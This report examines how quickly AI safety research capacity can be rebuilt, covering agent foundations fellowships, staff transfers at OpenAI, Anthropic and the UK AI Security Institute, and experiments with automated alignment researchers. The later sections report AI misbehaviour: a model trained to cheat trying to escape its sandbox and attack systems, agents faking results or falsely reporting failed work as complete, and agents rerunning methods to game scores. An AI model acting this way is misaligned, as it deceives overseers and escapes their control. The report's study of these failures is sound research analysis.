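*Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) is the most candid account of an agent foundations fellowship. Alex Altair, a former MIRI and MATS fellow who leads the research group Dovetail, advertised the fellowship in September 2024. He had 14 applicants and took three, plus one person he had already worked with. A $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it. After three months the fellows had written useful explanations of existing work and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Altair found that most of the time had gone on getting people up to speed, as in a project he led earlier, so he extended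 the fellowship by about four months.

Three months may overstate how much work the introduction takes. By mid-February 2025 Altair had paid the four fellows for about 1,000 hours at $25 an hour, or about 250 hours each, which is a little over six weeks of full-time work. Full-time fellows might start producing research sooner, though some of the delay may come from mathematics that people absorb slowly however many hours they put in. Altair compared the fellowship with similar programs whose participants did publish within three months. Most of their projects were built around experiments, so participants could train a small model, run a test and write it up whatever the outcome.

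Altair's own career also gives rare evidence of how fast someone can become a mentor. By his account, he was already leading four people when he had done research for three years without producing a result. He said he didn't know how good he was at mathematics or at leading a group, and he couldn't keep up with the four separate technical projects he had assigned. In an agenda with plenty of senior people, he might have spent longer as a junior colleague. A later cohort was larger and had too many final talks to fit into one day, according to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*.

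MATS lists about seven streams in its fellowship's theory track for Autumn 2026, and only Demski's is devoted to agent foundations. The others cover subjects that include the theory of interpretability and the welfare of AI systems. Demski describes an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. An excellent mathematician with no philosophy could still be an acceptable fit, but might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. MATS expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results after the ten weeks end.

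Another route is PIBBSS, which brings people from fields such as physics and philosophy into AI safety. In its 2026 summer fellowship, Vanessa Kosoy offered projects on her learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to give alignment a firm mathematical basis. She wanted applicants who had already proved original theorems, typically doctoral students or postdocs. Such people have trained for years before they hear of agent foundations, and universities keep training more of them whatever alignment funders do. Anyone reviving the agenda could therefore recruit mathematicians fairly quickly, but would still have to teach them which problems are worth solving.

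AFFINE has turned to teaching. From 28 April to 28 May 2026 it held a residential seminar near Prague, with board and lodging paid. The aim, according to AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, was to give newcomers a deep understanding of large parts of the alignment problem. So many people applied that the organisers added an online version, according to Bagiński and Roberts in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*. Participants did much of the teaching themselves, and AFFINE later described the seminar as a retreat driven by peer tutoring. Peer tutoring is a sensible way to teach many beginners with few mentors, and it may work well for the basics. It is much too soon to know how many of the participants will still be working on the agenda in 2028.

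### How many people are left

Nobody publishes a count of agent foundations researchers, and any estimate depends on how the field is defined. In the dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, mattmacdermott and others include conceptual and formal work on intelligent behaviour in general, which is much broader than the decision theory and logic that MIRI was known for. The estimates here use a fairly broad definition but leave out most interpretability research.

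The number of mentors could be from about 5 to 20. AFFINE named at least 12 for its seminar, including Demski, but some of them mainly work on other things, and teaching for a month takes less commitment than supervising research. At least five people supervised longer projects in 2025 or 2026: Demski at MATS, Kosoy at PIBBSS, Altair and a colleague at Dovetail, and Wentworth, who is teaching Duleba. There are surely a few more, particularly in universities.

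Perhaps 10 to 25 trainees a year start a project lasting months. If Demski runs a stream in two MATS cohorts a year, he would take two to nine people at the ratios MATS has reported. Dovetail adds at least four, and probably more since its expansion. The rest come from PIBBSS and from private arrangements like Duleba's. The estimate includes seminar participants only if they go on to a project.

The best clue to the number of people working on agent foundations is the planned size of a conference. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for about 35 people at a five-day meeting in March 2026, the third of its kind. Some attendees were probably students or visitors, and some researchers probably did not attend. A total of 30 to 70 people seems plausible, including trainees and people who do the work alongside a doctorate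 or another job, but this estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

These numbers don't suggest that the agenda collapsed when its main institution dropped it. There may even be more trainees now than in MIRI's last years of research, when MIRI wasn't trying to grow the team. But the agenda has no large employer to hire them afterwards, and a three-to-seven-month program can't replace years of working with an experienced colleague.

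### Do the researchers add up?

Even an accurate headcount could mislead. Soares thinks alignment researchers in general "don't seem to stack", meaning that doubling their number doesn't roughly halve the time they need to finish. He thinks skilled newcomers tend to arrive with their own vision and push in a new direction, so they don't speed up the people who were there before. If he is right, 50 researchers are closer to 50 tiny teams than to one team of 50, and hiring another 50 would produce more attempts without bringing any existing attempt much nearer to completion.

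A good deal of experience in agent foundations fits this. MIRI's former researchers hadn't settled on a shared agenda or a leader when AFFINE's organisers tried to find them a home, and even their supporters advised against pushing them to. Altair's four fellows chose four different projects. tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tells newcomers to expect to forge their own path and to defer to others as little as they can. He spent about a decade on the problem and tried to mentor others, and he advises mentors to keep their guidance abstract so that trainees find new ways of thinking. A mentor who follows that advice is deliberately training people not to stack. (He has also come to think that work on raising human intelligence is a better investment than alignment research.)

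One objection is that a confused field needs separate directions. In a comment on MIRI's 2024 strategy, a reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same philosophical assumptions. The reader compared them with late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. More people with different assumptions would raise the chance that one of them finds the right concepts, perhaps suddenly. This is consistent with Soares's view, since the efforts of people who search separately still don't combine. But adding such people can be worthwhile, as long as at least one direction is short enough for one person or a small group to finish in time.

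Some agendas, however, are designed so that researchers can build on each other's work. Kosoy says hers has many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel, but lacks researchers. She gives PIBBSS fellows a list of projects, which typically involve making an existing idea more detailed or rigorous. Altair concluded that some of his fellows would have been just as happy with more closely related projects, and that he could have arranged for more collaboration. How scattered the projects are therefore depends partly on how people organise the work. They are probably most scattered at the start of a line of research, and less so once someone has turned a vision into a list of problems.

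This makes apprenticeship more important for rebuilding than the number of people. Duleba's full-time job is to understand Wentworth's work, while explaining it is a side task for him. A few hours of his explanations give her about a week of material. If "a few" means four, he can keep one apprentice fully occupied with only a tenth of his working week. She has also found that he has a lot of background knowledge he never properly wrote down, and part of her job is to write it up. If Wentworth had left the field in 2025, anyone trying to revive his line of research would have had to do without that knowledge.

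A funder who can support only a few people should therefore worry about any line of research that just one person understands. Funding a second person who understands it well enough to continue it would help a later revival more than funding another researcher to pursue their own vision alone, though it would help less in the search for new ideas.

### The argument for insurance

In 2024 Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, although he thought some of the basic research it supported had a low chance of success. *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024) details his reasons, which come close to an insurance argument. Such work might be critical if AI systems turn out to be no good at helping with alignment, or if their abilities jump more suddenly or AGI arrives later than he expects. He preferred MATS's mix of basic and applied research as a strategy for the whole field. But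 AI companies and MATS already covered the applied side, and the large funders had been moving away from agent foundations, so he saw a case for paying someone to fill the gap.

These possibilities call for different preparation. If AI abilities jump suddenly, nobody will have time to train anyone, and only existing results and experts will help. If there is more time than expected, funders could in principle wait and restart the agenda later, but funding it now as insurance is still worthwhile because restarting is slow. Kidd put the ideal training period for a Connector, the type of researcher who comes up with new agendas, at 12 to 24 months in a good program with mentors already in place. At the time, MATS offered ten weeks and an optional four months.

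Nora Ammann, who had led PIBBSS until that June, replied to Kidd that she hadn't been entirely happy with its research output in the first two years. She had seen many theoretical ideas that seemed compelling but came to nothing, because the researchers lacked the contact with real systems that would have shown them whether they were making progress. PIBBSS had responded by bringing in some experimental work. This worried Kidd, who thought that a program that drifts toward mainstream interpretability stops insuring against anything. Another reader, Adam Scholl, doubted that scientists like Darwin or Shannon had depended on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director, thought that Shannon had benefited from the engineering around him, and that communities that get rapid feedback come up with better concepts.

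MIRI's judgement is the most serious objection to Kidd's argument. Its leaders had sponsored the team for years and praised its work as they let it go. If they are right that the problem is beyond present-day researchers even with decades to spare, the agenda would be poor insurance even if timelines are long. But they had also lost hope in nearly every other technical approach, so their pessimism is little evidence of how agent foundations compares with the alternatives. And if the reader's estimate of 10 to 20 original attempts is right, the field has hardly been able to test how hard the problem is.

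The case for keeping agent foundations research alive depends heavily on its chance of success. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is 15 years away, and that a well-staffed effort would then have a 10% chance of finding something essential. Keeping the agenda alive now would have at most a 2% chance of leading to that discovery, and less if a later restart could do the same job. That chance would be well worth about a million dollars a year. The researchers' time matters more than the money, because several dozen mathematically able people could be doing something else. If the 10% were 0.1%, which is closer in spirit to MIRI's position, they would probably do more good elsewhere. The funder can use forecasts of AI progress to revise the 20%, but is likely to learn more about the 10% only from work on the problems themselves.

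## OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute: moving experienced people instead of training new ones

A funder who wants to revive an agenda can do it faster with lateral hires, experienced researchers or engineers who move in from another field or team, than by training students. Since 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government have each moved large groups of experienced people into safety work, and OpenAI has also broken up a team it built this way. How well such moves can replace a training pipeline depends mostly on the kind of work people move into.

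### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and would get 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

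OpenAI filled the team largely with people from its earlier alignment team and other parts of the company. The announcement also urged successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch to it. Sutskever and Leike believed that alignment was fundamentally a machine learning problem, so researchers from that field would already have most of the skills.

The team lasted about ten months, which was too short to test that belief, and it seems to have been short of computing power for much of that time. About six people familiar with its work told Kahn, for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), that the team never got close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. One of them said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. These sources were anonymous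 and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but Leike also complained publicly that the team had struggled for computing power. The researchers still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

The sources also told Kahn that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share. He stopped working with the team after joining the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. An agenda inside a company therefore needs a senior person to defend it as well as researchers, and a fellowship can't supply that senior person.

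Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. The company then disbanded the superalignment team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 in all. OpenAI described this as integrating superalignment across its research, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024).

### Researchers lost to a company and researchers lost to the field

Leike had joined Anthropic by the end of the same month. He announced that his new team would work on scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge work they couldn't check alone), weak-to-strong generalization (getting good behaviour from a strong model when only a weaker supervisor is available to train it) and automated alignment research. Fortune (2024) described the role as almost identical to his old one. The agenda lost perhaps two weeks of his work when he moved from leading a team at OpenAI,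 plus the time he needed to assemble new colleagues. Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, that June.

More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. These are rough estimates from a critic of OpenAI, and they count people working on the subject across the company, not just the Superalignment team. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

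Goldman names several of the people who left but doesn't trace where they went, which matters more to a research agenda than their leaving. OpenAI lost 14 of 30 people, or 47%. If half of the 14 carried on with the same research elsewhere, that research would have lost 7 of the 30, or 23%. Kokotajlo himself left OpenAI but still works on AI risk, and now runs the AI Futures Project.

The damage was limited because at least one rival wanted the same kind of research. MIRI's agent foundations researchers had no such employer to go to when their team closed a few weeks later. If several companies dropped an agenda together, perhaps because they had all read the same forecasts, its researchers would be in the same position as MIRI's, but with more of them competing for the same small grants.

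In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded another team with "alignment" in its name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Promoting the mission isn't technical alignment research, so adding the seven to the Superalignment losses would overstate how many alignment researchers OpenAI had dispersed.

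### The UK institute: 23 researchers in eight months

The British government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 with £100 million of funding, according to Computer Weekly. When the chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI (the most advanced models), Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

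The taskforce measured its growth in combined years of frontier AI experience. The table's 2023 figures come from the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) and its second (Hogarth, 2023). The later figures come from Hogarth (2024, in *AI Safety Institute*), the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) and the AI Security Institute's website.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience |
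|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | not given | over 50 |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |
| Mid-2026 | over 100 "technical staff" | not given |

By February 2024 the UK AI Security Institute's 23 researchers had 168 years of experience between them, or about seven years each. Even if all 23 had joined on the first day, they could have gained only about 15 of those years at the institute, so at least nine-tenths of their experience came from other employers and universities. The institute assembled this team in less time than one MATS fellow's extension takes, because it hired people who were already trained.

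The UK AI Security Institute's early recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety nonprofits, including Redwood Research. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on governance. When Hogarth was first hiring, in July 2023, one potential recruit doubted that Hogarth would ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who is known for "debate", a proposed method of aligning superhuman AI. About seven months later, Irving left Google DeepMind, where he had been leading the Scalable Alignment Team, to join as a research director. Moving people between employers doesn't add to the world's alignment workforce unless the move lets them do more alignment work or attracts others to it.

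Recruitment was hard even with plenty of money. The institute couldn't match company salaries, and the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report (2023) describes persuading leading researchers to join the government as the hardest challenge it faced. Growth in experience slowed after the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The team had added about 100 years of experience in the seven weeks before the October report, but it added only 18 between November and January. People senior enough to be useful immediately also usually have other options. David Krueger returned to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, announced as a research director in October, had stepped back from that role by February.

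In February 2024 Hogarth wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The institute's anniversary post that November gives no staff number, so it is unclear whether he got them. The figure of over 100 for mid-2026 may cover more kinds of job than the earlier counts.

The institute's recruits spent most of their first year on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and Ilott and Leung report evaluations of 16 models in *Our First Year*. That is a lot for a new team, but testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks can draw on existing expertise in security and software. Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that the institute's more foundational safety research was still to come. Two years later, the institute was funding 60 outside alignment projects with £27 million, about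 £450,000 each, so its own hiring hadn't removed the need to pay researchers elsewhere.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic made a faster and larger transfer in 2026, entirely from its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in early April its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

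Fortune (2026) also dates the start of the move to April, though it was relaying Anthropic's account. Anthropic published the figure on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, but most of the reassignment came before those incidents and wasn't a response to them.

Two or three months was enough because the engineers already knew the company's code and the security team could give them well-defined tasks. For example, they cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Engineers can check whether such work is done. Anthropic didn't ask the product engineers to take on tasks like "find out whether the model has bad intentions", for which it couldn't have written such clear criteria.

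By its own account, Anthropic also overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside organisations, where the disclosed incidents happened. More engineers could certainly have helped there, since one cause was an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake, but someone first had to recognise evaluations as a priority.

Engineers may find it harder to fill Anthropic's shortage of reviewers for training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. A badly designed environment can teach the model to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and the backlog grew. The company froze changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Reviewers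 also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say how experienced those reviewers were, so the errors might have come from inexperience, haste or too many earlier false alarms.

Its researchers also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat, then placed it in simulated security tests. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's publicly available models did. Good engineers can build and run such a test, but it takes alignment experience to suspect that cheating on training tasks might lead to attacks elsewhere, and to know which comparison would show it.

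In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release hadn't warned it of misalignment this severe, and called the subject "unsettled science". Nobody had tried the product engineers on alignment research, so this doesn't prove they would have failed at it. Their reassignment is good evidence that a company can create security capacity in a few months, but it shows almost nothing about how fast a company could create alignment researchers.

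### The cost of changing research area

A much larger study, *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), analysed about 26 million scientific papers and 1.7 million US patents to measure what happens when researchers move away from what they know. It measured how far each paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals the paper cited with those the author's earlier papers had cited.

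The measure is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of journals. Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists contain the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no journals in common. Suppose a chemist's earlier references were split equally between two journals. A new paper that cites only the first has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the earlier work, so its pivot is 0.29. A paper that cites neither journal has a pivot of 1.

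The study counts a paper as high-impact if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers closest to the author's earlier work reached that level 7.4% of the time, and those furthest away 2.2% of the time. The difference was smaller for patents, at 8.0% against 3.8%. The penalty appeared in almost every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

If those rates applied to alignment and everyone wrote the same number of papers, replacing ten specialists would take about 34 newcomers from distant fields. But the rates may partly reflect who chooses to move, since researchers whose work is going badly have more reason to try something else. To address this, Hill and colleagues looked at researchers who moved because of outside events, such as the retraction of papers they had built on, and found that the penalty persisted.

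The COVID-19 pandemic drew scientists into research that was often unusually far from their earlier work. COVID papers had more impact on average than other papers, but those by scientists who had moved furthest had less impact than those by scientists who had moved less. Sudden demand therefore made moving more worthwhile without removing the penalty for moving far.

This may not apply well to alignment. The field is young, so most of its senior people made a large pivot to enter it. A paper that applies standard machine learning methods to an alignment question may cite mostly the same conferences as its author's earlier work, so the measure would record a short move even if choosing the question required quite different judgement. Alignment researchers also often publish on forums, which a measure based on journals would not count.

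The comparison can also be the wrong one for a funder. A newcomer to a mature field competes with thousands of specialists who know the subject better, but in an agenda with ten researchers, the alternative to hiring a newcomer may be leaving the problem alone. Even a weaker researcher could be worth more there than a stronger one would be on a crowded problem. But having few specialists also makes the move harder, because fewer people can warn a newcomer about approaches that have already failed. A virologist who moved into COVID research in 2020 could find colleagues who had studied coronaviruses for years, while a physicist who moves into agent foundations may depend on one busy person. The penalty for moving into alignment could therefore be smaller or larger than in *Nature*'s data, and nobody has measured it.

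### What transfers can refill, and how fast

Organisations can restaff security engineering, monitoring and much of the software work behind evaluations within months, as long as someone can specify what needs doing. Anthropic took about three months using its own engineers, while the UK institute took about eight to hire a team from outside and start testing unreleased models. A funder could reasonably let this capacity shrink, because other industries keep training people with these skills.

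In experimental alignment research, a strong machine learning engineer can run experiments on an existing agenda, but MATS's interviews suggested that someone from outside the field would need six months or more of extra training. Newcomers also need someone to choose the experiments. Anthropic's security team directed its 150 engineers, and Leike could start again quickly at Anthropic because he brought his own research program. Reviving an agenda by transferring people would probably work the same way, with a few specialists directing a much larger number of newcomers.

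Theory and the choice of research questions are the hardest areas to restaff. Despite her software experience, Duleba needed months of study to get into Wentworth's line of research, even with him there to explain it. There are also fewer people to hire. The UK institute could hire 23 experienced people because thousands were working on frontier AI, but agent foundations probably has fewer than 23 mentors in total, so a new institute probably couldn't hire that many.

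For an agenda that has been cut back, the best lateral hires are the people who used to work on it. They have already switched into the area once, and they may remember which approaches failed and why. In May 2024 OpenAI could have reassembled its Superalignment team in days, since about 25 of its members still worked there. Each later resignation made that harder. A funder who cuts an agenda could keep a list of where its researchers go and occasionally ask them whether they would return. The list would get less useful every year, as some of them forget much of the work or start careers they prefer.

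## Automated alignment research in 2026: can AI labour shorten the lead time?

A funder who can't find enough former researchers might hope to restart an agenda with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own by running code and searching the web. Agents don't need years of mentoring, and a company can run as many copies as it can pay for. If agents could do the research, the lead time might fall from years to days. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that adding automated researchers is far easier and cheaper than adding human ones, and that thousands of agents could in principle do months of human research in hours.

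Their evidence was an experiment at Anthropic, with Leike among the co-authors. Nine agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. In five days the agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers, while two of the researchers had closed 23% after a week of tuning existing methods. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic published a broader test with ten problems in August 2026.

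### Ten failures with ready-made tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on these kinds of misbehaviour:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when the user disguises it |
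| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
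| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their briefing defined the failure, named three to five benchmarks (standard tests) and gave the untrained model's score on each. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and submitted its code to another model that checked for cheating. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard before trying again. They never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

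The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If the model scored 40% before training and 70% after, the method had closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. A method that made no gain on one of the benchmarks had a combined score of zero. The team also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

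The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods the team selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures together. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

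These results are impressive, but they rest on a lot of earlier human work. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already studied widely, and the agents relied on that literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one approach that built on a published idea. When the team left out the literature review, the sycophancy score fell from 29% to 21%, though that was a single run. An agenda that funders had neglected for five years would have fewer papers for agents to read, and perhaps no benchmarks. Chen and colleagues originally called their report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later added "well-characterized" to the title and dropped "reliably", which made it more accurate.

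### The comparison with 28 researchers

The team also gave 28 people up to eight hours each to devise a training method. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored these in the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

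Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. The agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best of roughly four human ideas, which is about 20 attempts if they spread the 150 evenly over 48 hours. A researcher with 20 attempts would probably have improved too. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero, in some cases because the method damaged the model's general abilities, a problem its inventor might have fixed after one trial run.

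The difference in cost is harder to explain away. The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processor. At that rate, running five agents on a failure for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than a researcher earned in seven hours.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents didn't need a senior researcher to suggest a training method, but they still relied on people to pick the failures, validate the benchmarks and write the rules for every run. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

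### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much less information to start with. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

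The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Their first hypotheses were much like those the original authors had tried early on. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When its first attempts at a detector failed, one agent decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. A mentor would be useful at these moments, when a trainee has to judge whether a failed test rules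 out the idea or was just a bad test.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team reran one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures.

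Both these agents and Anthropic's automated researchers ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of model can't explain why one experiment succeeded and the other failed. Of the several differences between the set-ups, the most important is probably that Anthropic's agents had a numerical score to improve, whereas Kirgis's had to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer.

Results from October 2026 support the same conclusion. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at American national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up research and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they claimed work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cheating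 of this kind, so honesty may vary a lot with the agent and the set-up. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and repeatedly turned them into finished papers, but AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty.

Evidence from inside a leading company is more favourable to agents, though people are still heavily involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so this figure covers only those where success was easiest to judge. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

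### Can anyone tell when the agenda has made progress?

Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can reliably agree whether an answer is correct, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Fixing sycophancy became a fairly crisp task once it had good benchmarks. An agent can change the training, measure whether the model still gives in to users, and try something else half an hour later.

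Agent foundations has no agreed test for whether a new idea is good. If an AI agent proposes a new definition of what it means for a system to have a goal, researchers might need to build on it for years to find out whether it is any good, and they could still disagree. AI agents could produce a thousand such definitions in a day, but a researcher like Demski would still have to read them.

Some tasks in a theoretical agenda are crisp, though, and Bowkis and colleagues count proving a mathematical result as one. Agents might therefore speed up work on Kosoy's list of well-defined problems but help much less in deciding what belongs on it. None of these experiments tested this.

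Building a benchmark might make an agenda crisp, but Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, thinks that building benchmarks is itself mostly conceptual work. He expects agents to become good at running alignment experiments anyway, because the skills are much the same as those needed for ordinary AI research. He thinks conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers no verifiable sign of progress, and that anyone who automated it well would have nearly solved alignment. If he is right, a funder can't plan to revive a conceptual agenda with agents that can do the whole job, because by the time they exist the agenda may have little left to do.

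*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether agents can build the tests, because it had an agent design benchmarks for other research agents. Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark that was too easy to reveal much, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98 out of 100. On a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve their reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5 scored 83 when a person gave the designing agent one sentence of direction, and 66 when a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the sources. The comparison is imperfect because the unaided agent ran only once and picked a different subject. Still, one sentence from a person who knows what matters helped much less than a detailed plan, and a neglected agenda may have very few people who could write that plan.

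Agents could even set such an agenda back if too few experts were left to check them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at spotting. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so twenty agreeing results may be little stronger evidence than one. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful, and proposes using agents that are good at experiments to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate alignment work. That could gradually let people check more of the field's work, but they would first have to trust the experiments.

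### Mentors' reach and junior jobs

Agents let an experienced researcher direct more work, but how much more depends mostly on how long the results take to check. For example, a mentor who has ten hours a week for supervision and needs two hours to judge each result can handle five results a week, however many agents are running. Automatic scoring removes most of that checking, which is how three researchers could oversee 1,601 proposed methods. They still needed monitors, which caught cheating in 39 cases. Usually the agent had rerun an unchanged method so that it could score higher by chance.

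When a task has no score, the mentor can't rely on the agent's own report of whether it succeeded. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes tests of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But this ratio measures effort, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole is unlikely to speed up by as much as its individual figures suggest.

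The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought agents helped senior engineers far more than junior ones. In their experience, senior engineers noticed and fixed an agent's badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and built something that others had to rewrite. They also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. These are opinions rather than measurements, and agents have improved a good deal since the interviews.

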